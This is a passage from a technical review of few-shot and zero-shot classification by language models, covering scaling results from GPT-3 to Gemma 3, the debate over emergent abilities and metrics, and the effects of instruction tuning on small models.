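Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, analysed a task closer to sentiment labelling. Each input is a list of d numbers, and a hidden direction determines how likely each label is. The direction changes with every prompt, so the network has to infer it from ℓ labelled examples. The network uses linear attention, a simplified kind in which the examples enter as a plain average. Its score for label 1 is essentially

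score = x · A · (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + … + y_ℓx_ℓ)

where x is the new input, x₁ to x_ℓ are the examples, each y is 0 or 1, and A is a matrix of trained weights. The sum adds up the examples with label 1, and the network then checks whether the new input points the same way.

Rysmakhanov and colleagues showed that, for large d, this score behaves like

score = c × (true log-odds) + noise from a short prompt + noise from limited training

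The factor c determines how confident the network is. If c is too large, the probabilities are too extreme, but the network still picks the same label because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Accuracy depends on how large the noise is compared with the signal.

More demonstrations reduce the first kind of noise, and training on more prompts reduces the second. When d doubles, the network needs twice as many demonstrations and four times as many training prompts to keep the same accuracy. But more training prompts don't necessarily make the network's confidence more accurate, and can move it from underconfident to overconfident or back.

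With analyses like these, researchers can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect, and exactly what it depends on. Rysmakhanov and colleagues' formula matched both simulations and a linear-attention network they trained in full. With softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, longer prompts again brought the scores closer to the truth, but training on more prompts had a less straightforward effect. They expect that some conclusions, such as longer prompts always helping, depend on the simple averaging in their network.

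Neither theory can predict how many parameters a real model needs. Shi and colleagues measure size by attention directions or heads, but a billion-parameter transformer has many other parts. Rysmakhanov and colleagues don't vary the network's size separately from d, which also determines how complicated the inputs are. In both theories the labels are just numbers, so the network has no prior knowledge of what "positive" means and no bias toward it as a common word. Both networks also add up the demonstrations, and a sum is the same in any order, so they can't reproduce recency bias or other order effects.

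## How does few-shot performance grow with size, and is there a threshold?

Few-shot performance usually rises with model size, but the curve depends heavily on the task, the training data and the scoring. GPT-3's scores on entailment jumped between 13 and 175 billion parameters. In a 2026 test of Google's Gemma 3 models on a different task, scores jumped between 1 and 4 billion. Neither range is a general threshold, and some of these jumps reflect the form of the answers more than the models' ability to classify.

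### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Because the larger models did not see more text, this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. Across 42 benchmarks, average few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning from the prompt, though they warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark.

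Their results on SuperGLUE, the English original of the benchmark used for GaMS, show where the widening gap comes from. The table gives average scores over SuperGLUE's eight tasks.

| Parameters | No demonstrations | One | 32 | Gain from the first | Gain from the other 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 13.8 | −4.2 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 760M | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
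| 1.3B | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 13B | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 10.7 | 4.3 |

The gain from 32 demonstrations grew from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest. The first demonstration helped every model by 7 to 14 points, with no clear trend by model size. The growth came from the other 31, which lowered the smallest model's score, barely changed the next two, and added 2 to 4 points for the rest.

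Much of the gain from the first demonstration comes from one of the eight tasks rising from 0% to chance, which doesn't require learning the task. That task, word-in-context (WiC), asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Every GPT-3 model scored 0% on it without demonstrations. Giving the same answer every time would score about 50%, so the zeros must come from the prompt or the scoring. Moving from 0% to chance on WiC alone raises the eight-task average by about six points.

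The entailment task CB has a similar problem, since seven of the eight models scored below random guessing on it without demonstrations. If we leave out both tasks and average the other six, 32 demonstrations lowered the scores of all four models under 2 billion parameters by 0.6 to 1.8 points and raised the scores of the four larger models by 1.9 to 6.6 points. Some of the test sets have only about 100 questions, so the exact model size at which demonstrations began to help is uncertain. But the small GPT-3 models seem to have learned little from their demonstrations beyond how to answer.

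The gain from demonstrations doesn't grow with model size on every task. On TriviaQA, where the model writes short answers to general-knowledge questions, 64 demonstrations added 3 points at 125 million parameters, 12 at 1.3 billion, 16 at 13 billion and only 7 at 175 billion. Demonstrations can help a small model considerably when it has to write an answer. The largest model may have gained less than the 13-billion one because it already answered 64% of the questions correctly without demonstrations.

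### Tasks that stayed at chance

GPT-3 never learned to do WiC from demonstrations. The largest model scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 demonstrations, even though Brown and colleagues tried several ways of wording the task.

ANLI is an entailment benchmark with three labels and sentence pairs selected to be hard for language models. Even with demonstrations, all seven smaller GPT-3 models scored almost exactly 33%, the rate expected from guessing. On the hardest of ANLI's three parts, the 175-billion-parameter model scored nearly halfway between guessing and the best fine-tuned system.

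The table compares the entailment task RTE with COPA, the cause-or-effect task. Both have two options, and the scores are percentages with 32 demonstrations.

| Parameters | RTE | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| 350M | 48.4 | 64.0 |
| 760M | 46.9 | 72.0 |
| 1.3B | 50.9 | 77.0 |
| 2.7B | 56.3 | 83.0 |
| 6.7B | 49.5 | 83.0 |
| 13B | 60.6 | 86.0 |
| 175B | 72.9 | 92.0 |

RTE scores stay near chance for most of the range of model sizes and then rise, while COPA scores climb fairly steadily from the start. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 is weak at comparing two sentences, which WiC, RTE, CB and ANLI require. COPA is closer to predicting ordinary text.

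COPA also shows why a rising few-shot curve doesn't prove better in-context learning. Without demonstrations, scores rose from 66% to 91%, almost the same range as with them. The larger models were better at the task itself, and the demonstrations added very little.

### Sudden jumps and exact-match scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, started a debate about jumps like the one on RTE. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One of their examples was WiC. They reported that Google's PaLM beat chance on it at 540 billion parameters, which GPT-3 had failed to do.

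Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, using sets of 2,000 problems and accepting only exactly correct answers. With demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of the other problems. The 175-billion-parameter model got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training data, so the larger model had not simply memorised the answers.

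In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of k tokens right with probability

P(exact match) = pᵏ

| Accuracy per token | One-token answer | Two tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
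| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 rarely gets every token of a five-token answer right, so it appears unable to do the task. Raising that accuracy to 0.8 adds 30 points to the exact-match score, and raising it to 0.9 adds another 26. Steady progress on individual tokens therefore looks like a flat line followed by a steep climb. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly with size.

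Compounding explains only part of GPT-3's drop in accuracy on longer sums. If we treat each digit as a token, 80.2% on three-digit addition implies a per-digit accuracy of about 0.93. About 69% of five-digit additions should then be right, but the largest model got only 9–10% right, so per-digit accuracy must also fall as sums get longer. Brown and colleagues noticed that the model often forgot to carry a 1, and such mistakes aren't independent of the other digits.

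This argument matters for comparisons between generation and classification because SARI gives credit for partly simplifying a sentence, while an exact-match test gives none for a partly correct sum. A small model can therefore look capable on one generation task and incapable on another. Partial credit doesn't make the model more useful to someone who needs the correct sum, which it still gives only 3% of the time.

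### Why a one-word label needs another explanation

A label such as "positive" is often a single token, so k = 1, the formula gives p itself, and nothing compounds. Jason Wei and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2022, pointing out that jumps also occur on classification tasks.

Accuracy can still hide progress on a one-token label, because each item counts as either right or wrong. Suppose an item has two possible labels, and three models of increasing size give the correct one a probability p of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55. Only the third model gets the item right, but the squared error, (1 − p)², falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure of this kind, the Brier score, for multiple-choice tasks.

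Accuracy jumps if the correct label's probability passes 50% on many items at about the same model size. A label bias that affects every item could cause this, as in the toy model of bias described earlier. On RTE, however, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 stayed close to chance even after calibration, so bias probably wasn't hiding much ability. Comparing label probabilities across model sizes would test this more directly. If the correct label's probability rose with size while accuracy stayed flat, the models were improving in a way that accuracy didn't show.

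Errors can also compound when evaluators parse free text. If a model writes a usable answer 60% of the time and chooses the right label in 60% of those answers, its overall accuracy is 36%. Both rates could improve gradually while their product rose much faster.

### Small gains below 5 billion parameters

Newer small models also gain fairly little from demonstrations. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, most of them base models. Five demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points, and some of the small models got worse. This small average gain fits the GPT-3 results if we exclude the tasks with faulty zero-shot scores. The average combines different benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether classification gained less than other tasks.

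The benefit of adding demonstrations may depend on the number of labels. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used language models to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services, giving them between 0 and 128 demonstrations and averaging the results over ten random selections. When separating illegal advertisements from harmless text, most models stopped improving at around 32 demonstrations. When choosing among 13 categories, they were still improving at 128.

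With two labels, 32 demonstrations provide 16 per label, while 128 demonstrations over 13 categories provide only about 10 per label. The models might need a similar number of examples per label in both tasks, in which case the second curve would level off at around 200 demonstrations.

The smallest models are missing from these curves. Wu and colleagues excluded Gemma 2B because it failed to give a permitted label up to 59% of the time, and they left Phi-3 Mini, another of the smaller models, out of the 13-category test for similar reasons. These exclusions make sense in a search for a working detector, but they limit the curves to models that could already answer properly. Likelihood scoring could have shown whether Gemma 2B was able to tell the advertisements apart.

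### Filling the prompt with examples

*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) studies tasks with even more labels. Three of its datasets contain requests to a bank or a digital assistant, which the model sorts into 64 to 150 types. Not all the labels fit into a prompt, so a separate network retrieved the examples most similar to each request. The language model then wrote an answer freely, and the retrieval network matched it to the closest permitted label.

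They conclude that small models can't use long prompts as effectively as large ones, but their "small" models are OPT 13B and LLaMA 7B. On the 64-label dataset, OPT 13B's performance levelled off with more examples and LLaMA 7B's got slightly worse, while OPT 175B and LLaMA 65B kept improving up to about 110 examples.

The results for the newer Llama 2 models suggest a difference of degree. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the prompt grew from 20 examples to its full length of about 4,000 tokens. "Five" and "ten" are the numbers of examples per label available for retrieval.

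| Dataset | 7B, five | 7B, ten | 70B, five | 70B, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| HWU64 | −0.4 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| CLINC150 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter (70B) model gained in every case, by 1.6 points on average. The 7B model gained 0.6 points on average, though its largest gain exceeded any of the 70B model's. A fourth dataset, of online comments labeled by emotion, fits the researchers' conclusion better. On it, the 7B model lost about a point in three of four comparisons, while the 70B model gained about four points in two of three.

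Much of the accuracy on these tasks came from retrieval. With ten examples per label to choose from, copying the label of the most similar example scored 85.4% on BANKING77, almost the same as OPT 13B's 85.7%. OPT 13B's score fell to 73.6% when the most similar examples came first instead of last. This looks like recency bias, so the problem isn't confined to models under 3 billion parameters.

### The jump in Gemma 3

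The clearest recent claim of a threshold in small models comes from a task with no labelled demonstrations. In *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*, Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models data records from sources such as weather stations and bus networks. Each model had to match each record to one of 228 standard formats and name the format's subject area. The prompt listed the options and included a sample answer, but no record paired with its correct format.

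For 30 of the records, the correct subject wasn't on the list. The table shows the percentage of the other 198 for which each model got both parts right, with any optional reasoning mode turned off.

| Family | 0.27–0.6B | 1B | 1.5–1.7B | 3B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 2 | – | – | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 5 | – | 27 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | – | 48 | 56 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | – | 40 | 86 | – |
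| Qwen3 | 20 | – | 49 | – | 95 |

Martella and colleagues report that Gemma 3 had a format score of 0.0 at both 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.7 at 4 billion. They propose a critical threshold between 1 and 4 billion parameters for this family. They tested no Gemma 3 model in between, so the improvement may have been gradual. In each Qwen family, the middle-sized model scored between the other two. The researchers suggest 1.5 billion parameters as a practical lower limit for this task, based on the Qwen2.5 results.

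Both small Gemma models repeated the prompt's sample answer, "WasteContainer", for most records. The 1-billion-parameter model gave a permitted but wrong answer for 186 of the 198 records. GPT-3 and probably GaMS 1B showed the same kind of copying, and here a single example of the output was enough to cause it.

When the researchers removed the list and the sample and asked each model to name the format in its own words, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.8 and the 4B model scored 0.4. The test had only ten records, so the smaller model's higher score could easily be chance. But eight exact matches out of ten would be unlikely if the 1B model couldn't identify the formats at all.

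Naming a format may require little understanding, because the record often contains the name. A simple program that compares words in the record with words in the list got 82% of the formats right, slightly more than the best language models' 80%. Phi-3.5 got only two of the 228 records right and gave unusable output for 190, despite its 3.8 billion parameters. The test seems to measure whether a model can find a name, match it to a long list and write the result in the required form, so it provides little evidence of how many parameters a model needs to learn a classification rule from examples.

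### Shot counts can reverse a ranking

Comparisons between sizes also depend on how many demonstrations the models receive. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, which has four topics. The smallest had 8 billion parameters, and Google and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of their models. The table gives macro-F1 by number of demonstrations.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
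|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was far ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one without demonstrations. The smaller model led by 23 points with two demonstrations, and the larger one led again with eight. Researchers who tested only one of these settings could conclude that increasing model size helps greatly or that it hurts performance.

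The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance. The changes in the two Llama models were too large for that, but their causes are less certain. The paper suggests that a few demonstrations lead the 70B model to reason about them instead of simply giving a label, and that with more demonstrations it goes back to giving only the label. A simpler possibility is that one, two or three demonstrations can't cover all four topics, so the model may favour the topics it has seen. But the 8B model did well with one or two, so missing topics can't fully explain the results. Counting how often each model chose each topic would help separate these explanations.

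The paper says the 8B model's performance drops at eight demonstrations because they overwhelm its context capacity. This is hard to believe, since eight short news items take up a tiny part of that model's context window. All the results come from one fixed selection of demonstrations, sorted by topic. Order alone can move a model from near chance to almost 90%, so another selection might produce quite different curves.

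A parsing problem initially made the 70B model's results look much worse than they were. With five demonstrations, the original script found no usable label in 76% of the model's answers, which gave an F1 of 0.26. A corrected script reduced the failures to 2% and raised F1 to 0.79. By the original figures, the 70B model would have seemed far worse than the 8B version, when the real difference was about five points.

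The cause of the parsing error isn't clear either. The paper attributes it to long answers and quotes one that ends with the correct label, "World". But the original script, as printed, should have found that word, and the quoted answer is longer than the models' 20-token output limit. Saving the raw outputs would let other researchers check such discrepancies, and the paper recommends logging a sample of those outputs.

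### Comparing the proposed thresholds

The possible thresholds come from very different tests. In the table, "text" means that the evaluators parsed the model's written answer.

| Size | Task | Models and training data | Scoring | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4B | 228 data formats, no demonstrations | Gemma 3, tokens not reported in the study | Text, exact match | Martella and colleagues found a jump, with no model in between |
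| 1.5B | The same | Qwen2.5, tokens not reported in the study | Text, exact match | Smallest model they considered usable |
| 5B | None | Models released up to 2024, with varied training | None | Lu and colleagues used it to define "small" |
| 8B | Four news topics, 0–8 demonstrations | Llama 3.1, about 15 trillion tokens | Text, macro-F1 | Smallest model in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* |
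| Over 100B | Entailment, up to 32 demonstrations on RTE | GPT-3, 300 billion tokens | Likelihood | Brown and colleagues found a clear lead over chance only at 175B |

Two of these sizes, 5 billion and 8 billion parameters, aren't performance thresholds. Lu and colleagues set their limit for "small" at 5 billion because models with 7 billion parameters still ran mostly in data centres in September 2024, and they expect the definition to change as devices gain memory. The 8-billion figure is the smallest size the AG News study tested. Smaller models can do reasonably well on the same dataset. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 71% after calibration.

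The other figures depend on when the models were made. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for the largest GPT-3 and 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model has less than a twentieth of the parameters but took more than twice as much computation to train. A threshold of 100 billion parameters in 2020 could therefore correspond to one of a few billion today, even if the computation required hadn't changed. The standard 3B model's score also supports this, since it was lower than that of a 1.7B model trained on far more data per parameter.

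Any size threshold depends on the task. With the same number of demonstrations, GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 77% on COPA and 51% on RTE, so it was above any threshold for COPA but below it for RTE. The two results for Gemma 3 1B suggest that the scoring method can matter just as much.

We can't defend a single parameter count as the point where few-shot classification starts to work, but we can defend a narrower claim if it names the task, the models, their training data and the scoring method. For example, GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on RTE with 32 demonstrations. Current small models have trained on far more text, so we can't use that result to predict how they would do on RTE.

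## Does instruction tuning make small models reliable classifiers?

Instruction tuning makes many small models better classifiers, but not reliable ones. It can teach a model to answer with an allowed label in the right format. It does much less to teach the model to infer a new input–label mapping from demonstrations, unless the training data requires that skill.

### What tuning can teach

Labels make up only about 1% of the training loss in a passage like the film-review prompt. Instruction tuning can raise this share, because developers often calculate the loss on the answer alone. If the answer is "positive", the label accounts for the whole loss, and the model trains on thousands of such examples.

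The prompts can also supply the label set. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, added a list of options to their classification prompts, roughly like this:

```
Is the sentiment of this review positive or negative?
I expected to be bored, and I was wrong.
OPTIONS: positive, negative
```

They added the list to reduce competition between different wordings of the same answer.

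A prompt like this one defines the task completely, so demonstrations would add little. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) point out that a model can do well during instruction tuning by reading the instruction and ignoring the examples. A tuned model may therefore do well on familiar labelling tasks but still fail when it must infer the rule from the demonstrations alone.

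### From FLAN to Flan-T5

In the first experiments, instruction tuning made small models worse at new types of task. Wei, Bosma and colleagues grouped 62 datasets into 12 types of task, and tested their tuned models, called FLAN, only on types left out of the training. To measure the effect of size, they tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They tested these models without demonstrations on entailment, factual questions and common sense. Tuning raised the average score of the two largest models but lowered it for the three smallest.

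"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity and left them worse at new ones. The smaller models may still have improved on some tasks, since the reported result is an average. At 137 billion parameters, instruction tuning helped a lot with entailment but improved only three of seven common-sense and pronoun tasks. Many of those seven were worded as unfinished sentences, so they already resembled ordinary text and an instruction added little.

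A year later, Google released the Flan-T5 models, the smallest of which has 80 million parameters. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that they did better than the earlier T5 models. FLAN has only a decoder, while Flan-T5 also has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions before the decoder writes the answer. Google also trained Flan-T5 on more tasks than FLAN, over 1,800 in total.

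Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested parts of the new recipe on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives scores in percent, first without demonstrations and then with them. The trained tasks are four question-answering and four entailment datasets. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was not in the training data.

| Training data | Trained tasks | MMLU |
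|---|---|---|
| Full Flan-T5 recipe | 73.8 → 74.8 | 50.3 → 52.4 |
| No few-shot prompts | 72.5 → 62.2 | 47.3 → 38.7 |
| No reversed tasks | 73.8 → 74.1 | 41.7 → 41.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 71.2 → 73.1 | 45.4 → 45.8 |
| The original FLAN data | 68.4 → 56.3 | 41.4 → 34.8 |

In a reversed task, the model gets an answer and has to produce the question. Leaving these tasks out of training lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by about 9 points but did not affect performance on the trained tasks.

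Adding demonstrations at test time lowered scores by 9 to 10 points when the tuning data had no few-shot prompts, but raised them slightly when the data mixed prompts with and without demonstrations. Tuning can therefore make a model worse at using examples, and a modest change to the data can prevent this. These results support the GaMS3 team's plan to add few-shot tasks to their instruction data.

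Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 8 to more than 1,800. MMLU scores kept rising in every model except the smallest, which peaked earlier. This is hard to explain if extra tasks simply use up a small model's capacity. But scores on the trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, especially in smaller models. Limited capacity therefore probably matters for remembering individual tasks.

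These experiments compare training recipes, and the table doesn't include an untuned T5, so it doesn't show the total benefit of instruction tuning. Flan-T5 was also trained on entailment tasks, so a good score on entailment doesn't show that the model could work out the task from a prompt alone.

### 72 models on 15 tasks

*Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that small models can classify. The study tested 72 models with 77 million to 40 billion parameters on 15 datasets, without demonstrations. A model it counts as small, with up to about 3 billion parameters, had the best score on ten of the 15. The table shows eight of the datasets and uses the study's parameter counts. Scores are accuracy for two-label and balanced tasks and macro-F1 for the rest.

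| Task | Always the commonest label | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.52 | 0.98 | LaMini-Flan-T5, 783M |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.50 | 0.96 | BLOOMZ, 3.6B |
| Financial news | 0.25 | 0.74 | LaMini-GPT, 838M |
| AG News topics | 0.27 | 0.73 | LaMini-GPT, 163M |
| YouTube spam | 0.53 | 0.72 | Falcon, 41.8B |
| ETHOS hate speech | 0.57 | 0.60 | BLOOMZ, 1.5B |
| TREC question types | 0.07 | 0.32 | MPT Instruct, 6.6B |
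| SemEval relations | 0.05 | 0.27 | mT0, 12.9B |

A model with 163 million parameters scored 0.73 on classifying news into four topics, well above chance, with no examples in its prompt. But the study included more small models than large ones, which gave small models more chances to come first. Some of the winners may also have been trained on these tasks. Lepagnol and colleagues removed mT0's scores on AG News, IMDb, Yelp and TREC because it had been trained on those datasets, but they don't mention doing the same for BLOOMZ, which was trained on the same collection. LaMini-Flan-T5 is based on Flan-T5, whose training included sentiment analysis.

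Model size had little relation to classification score. The correlation was statistically significant on only three datasets, positive on one and negative on two. The strongest was −0.29, on IMDb film reviews. However, this analysis pooled models from many families with different training, which could hide the benefit of a larger model within a single family.

Architecture mattered more: encoder–decoder and decoder-only models differed significantly on seven datasets. Instruction tuning had a significant overall effect for encoder–decoders (p = 0.009) but not for decoders (p = 0.67). GaMS is a decoder, as are most current small models, so the decoder result is more relevant. But it is only weak evidence that tuning has no effect, because the test combined scores from very easy and very hard tasks, and that variation could hide a moderate effect.

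The choice of scoring function made no significant difference on average either. The four functions included ordinary likelihood and Holtzman and colleagues' corrected score. The corrected score helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so its effects may have cancelled out.

Using one unoptimised prompt per dataset, the study shows that some small models can label sentiment and topics. None of its 15 tasks tests entailment, so it doesn't contradict GaMS 1B's poor results on SI-NLI.

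### Entailment after the same training

Elshabrawy and colleagues tested entailment directly, comparing decoders with encoder-only models like BERT. They turned each possible label into a statement and trained the encoders to classify statements as true or false. On a new task, the encoder predicts the label whose statement it gives the highest probability of being true. The researchers tuned the decoders on the same datasets, written as instructions.

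The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over several languages, on tasks that were not in the tuning data. XNLI is a three-label entailment task. In XStoryCloze, the model must choose the right ending to a story, and in XWinograd it must choose the noun a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Type | Parameters | XNLI | XStoryCloze | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | encoder | 110M | 34.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
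| mDeBERTa | encoder | 276M | 47.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 |
| XLM-R large | encoder | 560M | 45.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2 | decoder | 500M | 33.6 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2 | decoder | 1.5B | 34.7 | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 | decoder | 2B | 34.1 | 50.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | decoder | 70B | 41.7 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | – | – | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The three small decoders stayed near chance on entailment, while mDeBERTa, an encoder with 276 million parameters, scored 47.8% and beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A network of that size can therefore do some entailment without training on it, though the score is still poor. Being an encoder isn't enough, since mBERT is also an encoder and scored near chance.

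The small decoders scored about 50% on XStoryCloze, although small base models usually do well at choosing the more natural continuation of a text. This suggests that the tuning, the prompts or the mixture of languages may have hidden some of their ability. The statement format may also suit classification better than an instruction does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

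### Sorting requests with 41 models

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested whether 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters could sort requests by purpose, such as labeling "Set an alarm for 7am" as setting an alarm. The eight datasets had between 7 and 150 labels each. Each prompt listed every label and asked for the label only. Models wrote their answers freely, and an answer counted as wrong unless it exactly matched the correct label after minor clean-up.

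The table compares the accuracy of base models with that of their instruction-tuned versions. The average covers eight datasets, including MASSIVE, which has 60 labels, and gives most weight to the harder ones. ATIS, a set of airline requests, is a separate test that used five demonstrations.

| Model | Average, zero-shot | MASSIVE, zero-shot | ATIS, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.205 → 0.274 | 0.234 → 0.342 | 0.824 → 0.842 |
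| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.220 → 0.279 | 0.158 → 0.296 | 0.760 → 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.538 → 0.632 | 0.622 → 0.650 | 0.770 → 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.485 → 0.508 | 0.604 → 0.438 | 0.882 → 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.600 → 0.625 | 0.694 → 0.624 | 0.798 → 0.462 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.565 → 0.660 | 0.650 → 0.622 | 0.928 → 0.846 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.632 → 0.644 | 0.688 → 0.642 | 0.888 → 0.846 |

Ganesh and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised the average in all six comparable pairs, by 0.012 to 0.095. Their results table has seven such pairs, all of which improved. The tuned Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.632, higher than every 7-billion-parameter base model.

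They conclude that tuning matters more than moderate increases in size. This holds near the top of the size range but not among the smallest models. Going from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters raised the Qwen2.5 base model's average by 0.333, several times the gain from tuning at either size. Size matters much more here than in Lepagnol and colleagues' results, perhaps because these models had to write one exact label from a long list.

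The average also includes some losses. On MASSIVE, tuning lowered the scores of four of the seven models. All four had at least 3 billion parameters, while the two smallest models improved most.

On ATIS, the only test with demonstrations, tuning lowered the score in six of eight pairs, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, which fell from 0.890 to 0.404. (That pair is missing from the table because its zero-shot scores aren't comparable.) The tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored far below the 0.746 it would have gotten by always answering "flight". The tuning data for these models may have included too few prompts with demonstrations, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. But ATIS is a single skewed dataset, and the results don't separate wrong labels from invalid ones.

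The tuned SmolLM2 models show how much a low score can depend on the set-up. The 135-million, 360-million and 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged below 0.05 without demonstrations, but with them scored 0.806, 0.832 and 0.546 on ATIS. The demonstrations may have helped by showing the answer format, although much of the ATIS score could come from repeating "flight". The published zero-shot prompts also lack the chat markers that many tuned models were trained with, which might have lowered some models' scores.

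Even a small base model can classify well when there are only a few categories with clear labels. Without tuning or demonstrations, Qwen2.5 0.5B correctly labelled 85.2% of the requests in SNIPS, which has seven categories.

### Very small models

Instruction tuning has shown less benefit at around 100 million parameters. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained models with 100 and 140 million parameters for BabyLM, a challenge that limits training text to about as much language as a child encounters. They then tuned the models on telephone conversations, questions and answers about encyclopaedia articles, or both.

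For each language-understanding task, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the untuned model after further fine-tuning on that task. The differences were small, and no version was consistently best. Some of this could be luck, because if five tuned versions were only as good as the original, at least one would still beat it on a given task five times out of six.

Capone and colleagues found no clear benefit from instruction tuning when the models weren't also fine-tuned on the task. But their zero-shot tests covered grammar, world knowledge, keeping track of objects, and how well the models predicted human reading times. None required the model to follow an instruction and give a label, and the tuning data contained no classification tasks. The results therefore show that tuning on conversation and question answering doesn't improve general language ability much at this size, but not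 whether a model with 100 million parameters can learn to classify from instructions.

### Practising with few-shot prompts

A more direct approach is to train the model on the kind of prompt it will see later. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, did this with GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 770 million parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose one of the training tasks at random.
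2. Draw 17 examples from it and put the first 16, with their answers, in the prompt.
3. Add the input from the last example and adjust the weights to make its answer more likely.

With k demonstrations, the training maximises

log P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

The prompts contain no instructions, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Training took 4.5 hours on eight graphics processors.

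Min, Lewis and colleagues drew on 142 datasets and kept the training and test tasks separate. On 20 new classification tasks, the average macro-F1 rose from 37.4 to 43.4 after training on other classification tasks, but only to 38.1 after training on other kinds of tasks. They scored answers by likelihood, so the gain can't come from fewer invalid outputs, although weaker label bias might explain part of it.

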